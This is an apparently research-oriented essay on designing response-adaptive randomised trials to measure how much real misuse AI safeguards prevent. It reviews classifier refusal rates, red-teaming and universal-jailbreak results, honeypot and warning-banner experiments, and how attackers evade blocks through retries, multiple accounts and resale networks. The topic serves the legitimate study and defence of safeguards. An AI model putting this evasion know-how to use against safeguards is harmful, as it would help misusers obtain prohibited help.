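# Response-adaptive randomised trials of safeguards against AI misuse: how to run them and where their assumptions fail

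## What the trial is meant to find out

A response-adaptive randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance and changes the odds of assignment as results come in. Medical researchers developed the method to compare treatments while giving fewer patients the worse one. It could in principle help AI developers find out how much real misuse a safeguard prevents. A safeguard is any measure to reduce misuse of a model, such as a classifier that blocks requests, a warning or an account ban.

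A misuse attempt is a request, or a series of requests, for help with a prohibited harmful purpose, whether or not it succeeds. Successful misuse is an attempt that obtains the prohibited help. The two can change independently; for example, a good classifier might reduce successful misuse while people keep trying at the same rate. For each, the developer wants to know the difference between how much occurs with the safeguard in place and how much would have occurred over the same period without it. Current assessment methods don't measure this difference.

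### How developers assess safeguards now

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the governance research organisation GovAI, covers the evidence for five developer practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring use, controlling access, and running evaluations before release to inform the choice of safeguards. Evaluations run before release cannot measure how real attackers respond to the finished product.

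The safeguard described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) is well documented and shows what the evidence usually looks like. It guards Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block them.

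The headline refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic comes from a month of shadow deployment, which ordinarily means that a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper gives it as a share of all production queries. By the paper's definition, a million queries produce 500 flags. Suppose 400 of those flags fall on misuse and 100 are mistakes. The refusal rate doesn't show how much misuse the classifier caught, because it is 0.05% whether users sent 420 misuse queries, of which the classifier caught 95%, or 4,000, of which it caught 10%.

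A higher refusal rate does not imply a stronger defence. Of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare, the oldest refused the most traffic (0.073%) and was the easiest to break. A two-stage version refused the least (0.036%), but testers found serious weaknesses in it more often than in the final system.

Those weaknesses come from red-teaming, in which a developer recruits people to attack its own system. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight set questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the oldest system. But a rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If the attempts are treated as independent, its 95%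 interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the oldest system's rate.

The result also depends on who attacks the system. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak (a technique that works across most questions in a domain) for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a precise red-team figure doesn't measure how many people attempt misuse, how long they persist or where they go when they fail. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, rates models by what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. It warns that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help them. Misuse that moves to another account, group or provider instead of stopping is called displacement, and red-teaming a single model cannot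 reveal it.

One way to close the gap is to model the attackers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) have a red team measure how many hours it takes to evade a safeguard. They combine these measurements with a "willingness to pay" distribution, an estimate of how much time a novice would spend on causing large-scale harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard adds 40 hours of work. If one in ten would-be misusers would put in the extra time, misuse falls by 90%; if six in ten would, it falls by 40%. The red-team finding is the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from willingness to pay, which the model estimates partly from surveys of experts.

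Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that nobody can yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons development from solid real-world statistics, so the company set itself a largely qualitative standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

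### How a randomised trial would answer the question

Suppose eight accounts belong to people who want prohibited help, and we know in advance what each account's results over the next month would be with and without a new safeguard. Nobody could know this in practice.

| Accounts | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | succeed | fail |
| E, F (persistent) | succeed | succeed |
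| G, H (clumsy) | fail | fail |

Statisticians call the two entries in each row potential outcomes. Y(1) is an account's outcome with the safeguard and Y(0) is its outcome without it, scored 1 for successful misuse and 0 otherwise. The effect on one account is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over all the accounts. Here six of the eight accounts succeed without the safeguard and two succeed with it, so the average effect is 2/8 − 6/8, a fall of 50 percentage points.

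In reality, the developer sees only one of each account's two outcomes, because the account either has the safeguard that month or does not. The developer therefore has to compare different accounts, and a poor choice makes the comparison misleading. Suppose the safety team puts the safeguard on the four accounts that look most dangerous, E, F, A and B, and two of them succeed. Of the four accounts without it, C and D succeed and G and H fail. The success rate is the same in both groups, so the safeguard appears to do nothing, even though it stopped every misuser it could have stopped.

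Randomisation removes this bias. The developer randomly assigns each account to the safeguard group, which receives the safeguard under test, or the control group, which does not, so assignment doesn't depend on how persistent or clumsy the user is. Across all 70 ways of choosing four accounts from eight, the difference between the groups averages exactly −50 points. The estimate from any single assignment of so few accounts may be far from that average, but with thousands of accounts it will be close.

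Suppose 1,000 similar accounts arrive in each of two stages, where a stage is a period in which the odds of assignment stay constant. Under fixed equal allocation, each account has an even chance of being assigned to either group in both stages. In the first stage, the developer would expect about 375 successes among 500 control accounts and 125 among 500 with the safeguard. An equal split in the second stage would produce another 500 successes.

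Response-adaptive allocation uses the first-stage results to change the odds of assignment to each arm. If the developer moves to 80:20 in favour of the safeguard, the second stage should produce about 200 successful misuses among 800 safeguarded accounts and 150 among 200 controls. The total of 350 is 150 fewer than an equal split would produce. However, having so few controls makes the estimate less precise, raising the standard error of the second-stage difference from about 2.7 percentage points to 3.4. The developer chooses how far and how fast to shift the odds, and might reasonably decide not to shift them at all.

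### Whether anyone has run such a trial

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published randomised trial, adaptive or otherwise, of a misuse safeguard on a deployed AI model, though a developer may have run one and kept the results private. Response-adaptive allocation has been used in computer security, in a 2023 trial on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract and record attacks. Other published experiments each share some features with a randomised safeguard trial.

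The nearest trial in scale and method took place at Meta. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) assigned each of about 1.1 million Instagram accounts that classifiers had flagged as automated to one of two groups with equal probability. Responses to accounts in the control group followed simple rules, while in the test group a learning system selected among responses such as a warning, a CAPTCHA or a temporary ban. Over 14 days in 2023, scraping (the automated harvesting of user data) was 59% lower per account in the test group.

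The same design on Facebook gave a reduction of only 4.5%. Wilson and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to better rules in Facebook's control group and less tuning of the learning system there. A trial measures a safeguard relative to whatever the control group receives. The treatment was adaptive, since the learning system changed as the trial ran, but the odds of assignment stayed fixed at 50:50.

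*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of warnings shown to people who had typed banned terms linked to child sexual abuse material into a dark web search engine. The experiment included a randomised comparison of message wordings, measured by clicks on a link to a self-help programme. Messages with persuasive content drew more clicks than a neutral one. Because every group saw a warning, the comparison cannot show how much a warning reduces searching.

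The closest work on language models uses recruits or volunteers. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,000 attacks from players of a public game who tried to get defended models to reveal a password. The released dataset's name, "gandalf-rct", suggests a randomised controlled trial. However, people playing a game are a poor substitute for people with a harmful purpose.

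In a laboratory comparison, Anthropic split 24 novices equally into three groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the safeguarded model did no better than the group with internet search, and the group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. Anthropic does not state whether it assigned people to groups at random. With eight people in each group, the comparison gives some evidence of how far that jailbreak degrades the model's help, but it does not measure how often people misuse a deployed model.

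### Three assumptions

The eight-account example worked because of three things it took for granted, and a trial on a live model could violate any of them.

**The treatment is stable.** The safeguard must be the same for every account in the safeguard group throughout the trial, and so must whatever the control group receives. Developers have good reason to change a safeguard when they find a weakness, and Anthropic reports that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about one. A two-month trial might therefore test several safeguards under one name, and its result would be an average over versions, some of them already retired. Changes that reach both groups do less damage. Meta kept retraining its detection classifiers during the Instagram experiment, but both groups shared them, so the comparison between groups remained valid.

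**Participants do not affect one another.** Each account's outcome must depend only on its own assignment. If someone in the control group works out a jailbreak and posts it on a forum, accounts in the safeguard group may use it to succeed. A banned user who opens a new account may land in the control group and raise the misuse count there. Statisticians call such effects interference. Under interference, an account has more than two potential outcomes, because its result also depends on what other accounts were assigned. A developer deciding whether to release the safeguard to all users needs to know the full-deployment effect, which is the difference in misuse between giving everyone the safeguard and giving it to no one. Interference may make the difference between the trial groups depart from that effect.

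**The attacker population does not change.** People who arrive late in the trial should be similar to early arrivals in skill and in how often they attempt misuse. Drift breaks this assumption when the rate of misuse changes for reasons other than a response to the safeguard, such as a news event that prompts a wave of attempts. Attacker adaptation breaks it when attackers change their behaviour in response to the safeguard or the trial itself.

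Wilson and colleagues observed adaptation in a separate Instagram experiment. Adding a new warning to the learning system's options cut scraping by 15% over two weeks. A month later, the system was assigning the warning to only 4% of cases, down from 13%, and some abusive traffic was resuming almost as soon as the warning appeared. Overall scraping had still fallen in the meantime, but the warning had become less effective, which a trial that stopped after the first two weeks would have missed.

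Changes over time are a particular hazard when the odds of assignment also change. In the two-stage example, 80% of second-stage accounts go to the safeguard group, so a larger share of that group's accounts come from the second stage than of the control group's. If misuse falls between the stages for some outside reason, an analyst who simply pools the two stages will credit the safeguard with part of the fall.

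## What the honeypot trial did and what it showed

In October 2023, Highnam, Hanif and colleagues reported a trial that changed its allocation in response to real attacks on live servers (*Adaptive Experimental Design for Intrusion Data Collection*). They wanted to improve how researchers collect data on break-ins. Researchers usually put many identical honeypots on the internet, leave them there and record what happens, which yields plenty of attacks but doesn't show how much any one feature of the server contributed to them. Highnam and colleagues took control groups, interim analyses and changing allocation odds from medicine and tried them on a question whose answer they already knew.

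### Servers as participants

The participants were rented cloud servers, identical apart from one setting. Each ran the Ubuntu operating system in one of four US regions of a large cloud provider, which gave it a randomly chosen internet address. Each had four fake accounts with names that IT support staff often use, such as "administrator" and "support". The treatment was a flaw in ssh, the standard service for logging in to a remote machine, that made these accounts accept any password on the vulnerable servers. On the control servers, they accepted only the password "password".

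Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in to the servers, so the researchers counted any login as an attack. They shut a server down as soon as their monitoring detected a login, because an intruder could otherwise have used the machine to attack others. Each server therefore produced at most one event.

The trial randomly assigned the flaw to server addresses, and the attackers were not participants. One automated scanner could try servers with and without the flaw. The trial measured how much the flaw raises a server's chance of a break-in, not how any attacker's behaviour changes.

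Highnam and colleagues tested a flaw that lets attackers in, rather than a safeguard. They wanted to record as many break-ins as possible, as well as establish whether the flaw had an effect, so they shifted servers towards the group with more break-ins. A safeguard trial would favour the group with fewer.

The researchers acknowledge that the effect was never in doubt. A vulnerable server accepts every password, including those that open a control server. Testing such a large and certain effect is reasonable for a first demonstration, but it gives no information about the false-positive rate. To estimate that rate, they would have needed simulations, or trials in which the two groups of servers were the same.

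### How the three methods worked

Highnam and colleagues ran three separate trials, each with a limit of 12 hours and 200 servers (about $650). The first imitated ordinary practice, with 140 vulnerable servers and no controls. The second used fixed equal allocation in three four-hour stages. In each stage, they started 24 vulnerable and 24 control servers, six of each per region, and closed them all at the end. The third trial also had three four-hour stages and began with an identical first stage, but they used the results of each stage to set the size and split of the next.

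The researchers began the update by estimating the risk for each group and region with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use to estimate survival over time. Survival, S, starts at 1. At each break-in, the analyst multiplies S by (N − D)/N, where N is the number of servers still at risk and D is the number that attackers have just entered. With six servers and two break-ins at different times, S falls to 5/6 and then to 5/6 × 4/5, or 4/6. The risk is 1 − S, or 2/6 in this example.

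That is the share of servers that attackers entered. Kaplan–Meier differs from a simple proportion only when some participants leave early for other reasons, and in this design every server stays under observation until a break-in or the end of the stage. So although the researchers recorded the time of each attack, the allocation did not depend on whether it came in the first ten minutes or the last.

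The two groups' risks then went into a formula for the total number of servers in the next stage:

N = 2 × ⌈ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) × (zα + zβ)² / (p₁ − p₂)² ⌉

Here p₁ is the risk for control servers, p₂ is the risk for vulnerable ones, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The z terms depend on the error rates the trial accepts. A 5% false-positive rate gives zα = 1.96 and 90% power gives zβ = 1.28, so the squared sum is about 10.5. The trial needs more servers when outcomes within a group vary more, and many more as the difference in risk between the groups narrows.

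For the first stage, the researchers used a pilot dataset and assumed risks of 1% and 40%. The first bracket is then 0.0099 + 0.24 = 0.2499, and the squared gap is 0.39² = 0.1521. The formula gives 17.3, which rounds up to 18 servers per group, or 36 in all. But both staged trials started with 48, and a reader cannot reproduce that number from the printed method. Spreading 36 servers evenly over two groups and four regions would put 4.5 in each cell, and rounding that up to five gives only 40. The larger sample did no harm, since 24 servers per group give about 97% power by the same formula.

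Highnam and colleagues credit the formula to trial-planning software described in *Highly Efficient Clinical Trials Simulator (HECT)* (Thorlund, Golchi and colleagues, 2019), but they use their own allocation rule. It weights the split by the observed risks, so a group or region with more break-ins gets more servers in the next stage, and it sets no minimum for any group. HECT's rule instead starts with equal groups and then sets the allocation odds from the square roots of each treatment's probability of being the best.

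They also set three stopping rules in advance. The trial would end if it reached 200 servers, if the next stage called for fewer than ten vulnerable servers, or if the next stage called for the same number of servers as the last one, which they took as a sign that the estimates had settled. None of these rules tests for a difference between the two groups.

### What happened at each stage

| | Fixed equal allocation: control / vulnerable | Response-adaptive allocation: control / vulnerable |
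|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 24 / 24 | 24 / 24 |
| Stage 2 | 24 / 24 | 8 / 44 |
| Stage 3 | 24 / 24 | 0 / 19 |
| All servers | 144 | 119 |
| Attacks recorded | 42 | 50 |

In the first adaptive stage, attackers entered about 15% of the control servers, compared with the 1% the researchers had assumed. If the vulnerable servers' risk had been the assumed 40%, this narrower gap would have raised the next stage to 124 servers. The trial called for only 52, so the vulnerable servers' risk must also have been higher than expected. Working backwards from 52 with the formula puts that risk at about 54%, but this is a rough estimate because of the mismatch in the first stage.

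Of those 52 servers, 44 were vulnerable and eight were controls. All eight controls were in the two eastern regions, so the 24 vulnerable servers in the west had no local controls.

The uneven split also reduced statistical power below the calculated level, because the formula assumes equal groups. If the true risks were 15% and 54%, an equal split of 52 servers would give 90% power in that stage, while a split of 8 to 44 gives roughly 76%. Highnam and colleagues write that power analysis ensures the design's statistical confidence, but it cannot do so when the allocation departs from the split it assumes.

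The loss was much smaller over the first two stages together, because the first stage had supplied 24 controls. At the same assumed risks, the standard error of the pooled difference is about 8.7 percentage points for the adaptive trial's 100 servers and 8.9 for the fixed trial's 96. The two errors are this close only if attack rates stay the same from one stage to the next.

No attacker entered any of the eight control servers in the second stage. Following their rule, the researchers estimated the control group's risk as zero and assigned it no servers in the third stage. But if the true risk were still 15%, all eight servers would escape attack by chance about 27% of the time, and a 95% confidence interval for zero in eight extends up to 37%. A zero estimate also lowers the calculated sample size, because it removes the control group's term from the numerator of the formula and widens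 the estimated difference in risk between the groups. With the vulnerable servers' risk at 54%, the formula then gives 18 servers, close to the 19 in the final stage.

If this was an error, the rule could not correct it, because no control servers were running and so no new attacks on them could raise the estimate again. Reserving a few servers to guarantee each group a minimum share would have prevented the problem.

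### Did adaptation save time?

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in running time of at least 33%. Its introduction and conclusion state that the adaptive trial needed only 33% of the full duration, a reduction of 67%. But the adaptive trial ran all three stages, like the fixed one, and saved no time.

The 33% figure assumes that the trial stopped after the first stage, which it did not. Highnam and colleagues explain that they could have stopped then if the minimum of ten servers had applied to the control group as well as the vulnerable group, because the second stage called for only eight control servers. They exempted the control group because they also wanted to collect attacks.

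Even if they had stopped early, it would have had little to do with adaptation. The first stage had the same 24 control and 24 vulnerable servers under both designs, so a fixed trial with a conventional rule for stopping once the evidence is strong could have ended at the same point, on the same kind of data. Both designs had an interim analysis, which is what makes an early finish possible. The reason for stopping would also have been odd. A planned control group of eight means that the allocation has become very uneven, which can happen whether the evidence is weak or strong.

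### Did it record more attacks with fewer servers?

The adaptive trial used 17% fewer servers than the fixed trial and recorded 19% more attacks. Both percentages are correct, but the reasons for these differences still need explaining.

The saving in servers comes entirely from the third and last stage. The adaptive trial used four more servers than the fixed one in the second stage and 29 fewer in the third. The 19 servers it used in the third stage had no controls running alongside them, so they added attacks to the collection but almost nothing to the comparison between the groups. A fixed trial that ended after two stages would have used 96 servers, fewer than the adaptive trial's 119, and still had 48 controls.

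The adaptive trial had 87 attacks, 21% more than the fixed trial's 72, which is about what one would expect from its extra vulnerable servers. Attacks per vulnerable server, counting the few on controls, were almost the same, at 0.57 in the adaptive trial and 0.58 in the fixed one. A trial that assigned three vulnerable servers for every control from the start would probably have done just as well. Adaptation helps most when nobody knows beforehand which group will have more events, and the researchers already knew this.

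Anyone who wants only a large collection of attacks would do better without controls. The first trial had none, and its 140 vulnerable servers recorded 137 attacks. Part of that advantage comes from longer exposure, because those servers could stay online for 12 hours and servers in the other two trials for only four. If attackers have a 55% chance of entering a server in four hours, and the rate is constant, they have a 91% chance in 12. The number of servers is therefore a poor measure of the resources each trial used. At most, the trial without controls used 1,680 server-hours, the fixed trial 576 and the adaptive trial 476.

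Each method ran only once, so the comparison between methods is much weaker than the comparison within each trial. The difference between 50 and 42 attacks is barely more than one standard error, which would be about seven if every server's outcome were independent. The paper also does not state whether the three trials ran at the same time, so attackers may have been more active during one than another.

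The outcomes were probably not independent either. Between one and two hours into a stage, attack rates in the four regions began to diverge, as though attackers had reached one of the western regions first and then the others in turn. Highnam and colleagues looked for a scanner working through the addresses in order and found no obvious sign of one. They had not expected this instability, and they propose making it a reason to review future trials midway. If a single operation sweeps through a region, six servers there provide less information than six servers attacked independently, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

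The adaptive rule may have been responding to these fluctuations. In the second stage it put 16 of the 44 vulnerable servers in us-west-2 and eight in us-west-1. In the third it put four of 19 in us-west-2 and eight in us-west-1. With so few servers per region, a real change in attack rates would be hard to tell from noise.

The trial showed that scripts could run an entire adaptive trial automatically, with real attackers, interim analyses and allocation that changed every four hours, for a few hundred dollars. An AI developer would have to randomise something other than identical machines, but could reuse the timetable and automation.

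### Earlier trials on decoys

The trial by Highnam and colleagues may well be the first adaptive interventional study using honeypots. They describe it more broadly as the first interventional study using honeypots, but criminologists at the University of Maryland had randomised honeypots more than a decade earlier.

The Maryland trials are also closer to a test of a safeguard, since they tried to discourage intruders. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up target computers that rejected logins until an intruder had made a set number of attempts, then let them in. About half the computers displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use was illegal and that the system monitored its users. The first experiment, in spring 2011, had 86 computers, 42 of them with the banner. The second had 502. Intruders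 could return to the same computer for 30 days, so the researchers could measure persistence. The later trial could not measure this because of its shutdown at first login.

The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a summary from START, the terrorism research consortium that helped to fund the work, reports that the banner increased the probability of ending a session sooner by more than 20%. Maimon and colleagues could have reported the same trial as a success or a failure if they had chosen only one outcome.

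Later results were less encouraging. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention programmes, rates the banner "Ineffective" based on three studies. In one of them, Theodore Wilson, David Maimon and colleagues (2015) assigned 660 compromised computers to a shorter banner, surveillance software, both or neither. The banner had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands during their first visit or returned. In another, Testa and colleagues (2017) found no significant effect on the use of commands for moving around the system or for changing file permissions. Their study covered 502 computers, the same number as the second Maryland experiment and quite possibly the same machines.

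Warnings did better on a decoy website in Australia. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues built a men's fitness site with an advertisement for a fake pornography site, which offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Over seven months, 528 people clicked on the advertisement. The software sent them at random either straight to the fake site's front page or to a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version of the warning was plain text and the other added an animation.

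Of the people who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text warning and 38% of those who saw the animation. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar pattern from an earlier trial on the same fitness site. In that trial, 27% of visitors who saw no warning turned back from a fake site advertising "barely legal" pornography, compared with between 38% and 52% of those who saw one of four warnings.

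The 2022 trial also shows how an analysis can go wrong even when the randomisation is sound. People in the warning groups had two chances to turn back, one at the warning and one at the front page. Among those who reached the front page, 78% of the text group and 80% of the animation group tried to enter, compared with 64% of the controls. The rates were higher in the warning groups because the more hesitant visitors had already turned back at the warning, so an analysis of this last step alone would wrongly suggest that warnings encourage people to enter. Prichard and colleagues avoided the error by counting everyone the software had assigned to a group.

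The group sizes are harder to explain. The control group had 102 people, the text group 177 and the animation group 249. Prichard and colleagues attribute the imbalance to an algorithm that assigned each person independently and so did not guarantee equal numbers. But if each person was equally likely to be put in any group, the probability of an imbalance this large is less than one in a trillion. Either the odds were unequal, which would do no harm, or more people were missing from the records of some groups than others. Uneven losses could bias the result, for example if the missing controls were mostly people who had turned back. Comparing the planned and actual group sizes takes a minute and can reveal this kind of fault before anyone looks at the outcomes.

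None of these trials changed the odds of assignment as results came in. Like the server trial, they could not detect displacement, because a decoy records only what happens on it.

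## Deciding what to randomise and what the control group gets

To adapt the trial by Highnam and colleagues to a deployed model, a developer has to find a counterpart for each of its parts.

| | Honeypot trial | Safeguard trial on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | A rented server | An attacker's account, or several linked accounts |
| Treatment | A flaw that lets attackers in | A safeguard meant to stop them |
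| Control | The same server with one weak password | The same service with its existing safeguards |
| Recruitment | Start more servers | Wait for more attackers |
| Event | Any login | Successful misuse, which somebody has to judge |
| Events per participant | At most one | Any number |
| Aim of shifting the odds | More break-ins | Less successful misuse |

The most important difference from the honeypot trial is that the participants in a safeguard trial are the attackers themselves. They differ in skill and persistence, notice when something blocks them, and can try again.

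The developer can't recruit more eligible accounts. It can only set the odds of assignment and wait for accounts to turn up. If 40 eligible accounts turn up each week, a trial of 800 accounts takes 20 weeks.

Most accounts never attempt misuse, so the developer has to decide when an account enters the trial. One option is to assign an account when an existing detector first flags it, as Meta's Instagram experiment enrolled only accounts that classifiers had flagged. The detector has to run before assignment and work the same way for every account, because the two groups would contain different kinds of people if the new safeguard influenced who entered. With this design, the result applies only to misusers whom the detector can spot.

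### Requests, conversations, accounts or organisations

Smaller units are more plentiful, but the treatment can leak between groups more easily. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, call the exposure of control participants to the treatment "contamination" and give it as a reason for randomising whole groups of people.

**Requests.** Randomising each request separately gives the largest sample but the worst contamination, because a blocked user can ask again. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of prohibited requests, every request without it succeeds, and a user tries up to five times. If the safeguard covered every request, 41% of these users would eventually succeed (1 − 0.9⁵), down 59 percentage points from 100% without it. If a coin toss decided whether it covered each request, each attempt would have a 55% chance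 of success and 98% of users would succeed within five attempts, but comparing requests with and without the safeguard would show a 90-point fall in success.

**Conversations.** Randomising by conversation keeps a multi-step attack in one arm, but the user can start another conversation, and a warning in one may change what the user does in the rest. Advertisers have the same problem with cookies, the files a website uses to recognise a browser, because one person may have several. Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, prove that comparing treated and untreated cookies measures the effect of treating one more of a person's cookies, averaged over the number of their other cookies that are treated, whereas the developer wants the effect of treating all of a user's conversations.

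Suppose a user has four conversations, and each warning lowers the chance of misuse in all four by 5 points. Warning in every conversation then lowers it by 20 points, but comparing conversations with and without a warning shows a difference of only 5. Now suppose a single warning lowers the chance by 20 points in all four conversations, and further warnings add nothing. A warning then makes a difference only if none of the other three conversations has one. With 50:50 assignment, that happens one time in eight, and the comparison shows 2.5 points. With 80:20 assignment in favour of the warning, it happens 0.8% of the time, and the comparison shows 0.16 points. If a response-adaptive trial moved from 50:50 to 80:20, a useful warning would therefore appear to stop working.

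In Facebook's advertising data, Coey and Bailey found that cookie-level tests underestimated the effect on people by a factor of about three and needed two to three times as many people for the same power. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* reports that people with cookies in both groups are more engaged and spend more than others. Likewise, the most persistent misusers would probably be split between groups most often.

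**Accounts.** Assigning by account is the natural starting point, and it puts all of an account's requests and conversations in one group. But one operator may hold thousands of accounts, and one account may carry many people's requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to its models to AI companies that train their own models on the output. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the AI companies' traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An attacker with accounts in both groups can use whichever accounts work better.

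**Linked accounts.** The developer can reduce contamination by grouping accounts that share a payment card, device or phone number and assigning each cluster as a unit. The developer has to link accounts before assignment, and a new account that matches an existing cluster should join that cluster's group. It is better to link slightly too many accounts than too few, because a missed link leaves contamination in the trial, while wrongly linking two strangers reduces precision somewhat.

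**Organisations.** For business traffic, the organisation may be the only workable unit to randomise, because colleagues share tools and prompts and a developer often cannot tell a business customer's end users apart. But there are fewer organisations than users, and they vary enormously in size. Rutterford and colleagues advise against trials with few clusters (here, organisations), because chance imbalances between the groups become more likely and many methods of analysis work less well.

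For a consumer service, clusters of linked accounts are usually the best unit to randomise. They need a larger sample than independent accounts would, and the developer can calculate how much larger.

### How clustering changes the sample size

Suppose 30% of control accounts would obtain prohibited help, compared with 20% of accounts with the safeguard. For a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power, the formula from the honeypot trial gives 10.5 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1², or 389 accounts per group, assuming the accounts are independent.

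Accounts in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less information. Statisticians measure the similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. At ρ = 0, accounts in a cluster are no more alike than strangers' accounts. At ρ = 1, they all have the same outcome. If every cluster has m accounts, the developer multiplies the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For clusters of five:

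| ρ | Design effect | Accounts per group | Clusters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 389 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 701 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 1,634 | 327 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1,945 | 389 |

If outcomes within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the trial needs 389 clusters, because five identical accounts give no more information than one. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intracluster correlations between 0 and 0.2, but its typical cluster is a seminar group of different students. The correlation between five accounts run by one attacker could be much closer to 1. The developer can estimate ρ from old logs or update it during the trial, though Rutterford and colleagues note that nobody knows how early an interim estimate becomes stable.

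Ignoring the clusters raises the false-positive rate. If the analyst treats the accounts as independent, a nominal 5% rate becomes about 14% when the design effect is 1.8 and about 34% when it is 4.2. The rate also rises if the developer assigns accounts but analyses requests as though each came from a different person. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) warns that ignoring such dependence makes confidence intervals too narrow, and that the difference between groups can remain very uncertain even with millions of subjects.

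Real clusters also vary in size. If 990 of 1,000 clusters are single accounts and the other ten are networks of 401 accounts, the average size is still five, but the simple formula no longer works. Rutterford and colleagues give a version that replaces m with (CV² + 1) times the average size, where CV is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean. This equals the cluster size averaged over accounts rather than over clusters, which is about 322 here. At ρ = 0.2, the design effect rises from 1.8 to 65, and the trial would need about 25,000 accounts per group.

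Giving less weight to each account in a large cluster lowers the design effect to 4.8, or about 1,900 accounts per group. The estimate would then mostly describe lone attackers, because the ten networks hold 80% of the accounts but would get less than 5% of the weight. If the networks matter most, the developer should pair networks of similar size and randomly assign one of each pair to the safeguard. Tossing a coin for each of the ten networks would give a split of seven to three or worse about a third of the time.

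The simplest analysis records one outcome per cluster, such as whether any of its accounts obtained prohibited help. This avoids estimating ρ, but it treats a cluster that obtained such help once the same as one that obtained it a thousand times.

### Four possible control conditions

A control group with no safeguards is unrealistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on detecting misuse, describes separate monitors on requests and responses as standard for frontier models. A developer deciding whether to add another safeguard needs to know what it contributes beyond those monitors.

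Giving the control group **the existing safeguards without the addition** directly measures how much the addition helps, but the effect may be small. Suppose 60% of misusers would succeed with no safeguards, 10% with the existing ones and 5% with the addition. Detecting the fall from 10% to 5% takes 578 independent accounts per group. Detecting a fall from 60% to 5% would take only about ten per group, but that comparison would be of little use to a developer who does not intend to remove the existing safeguards.

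The control group can get **a weaker version of the safeguard**, such as one that has a higher threshold for blocking or covers fewer topics. This comparison suits a developer deciding how strict to be, because it measures how much more misuse the stricter version prevents and how many more legitimate requests it blocks. It can't show whether the safeguard is worth having at all. If the weaker version is already in service, the trial is a gradual upgrade, and nobody loses protection they had before.

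**Logging without blocking** means running the new classifier on both groups but letting it block requests only in the safeguard group. Both groups then get the same monitoring, which makes their outcomes easier to compare. However, the developer then has a record of answering requests that its own classifier flagged as dangerous. A separate block on the most serious requests in both groups would limit the damage.

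**A decoy endpoint** appears to accept the control group's prohibited requests but gives no harmful help. Prichard and colleagues did something similar on their fake pornography site, where anyone who clicked to enter waited five seconds and then saw a message about routine maintenance. Such a trial can measure whether a warning stops people from trying, but not successful misuse, because nobody in the control group can succeed. Attackers may soon notice that the answers are useless, and a legitimate user sent there by mistake would get the same answers.

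The decoy-site trials could leave their control groups without a warning because there was nothing harmful behind the advertisement. A later trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), sent 100 of its 474 participants straight to the fake site. In a trial on a real model, the control group could get harmful output unless the developer builds in a similar protection.

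### When withholding a safeguard is defensible

Medical researchers usually justify a randomised trial on the grounds that they are uncertain which treatment is better and that the patients have consented to the risk. A developer may also be uncertain whether a new safeguard does more good than harm, since it can block legitimate users or merely push attackers towards another method. But withholding the safeguard mainly puts third parties at risk, such as the targets of scams, and they have not consented.

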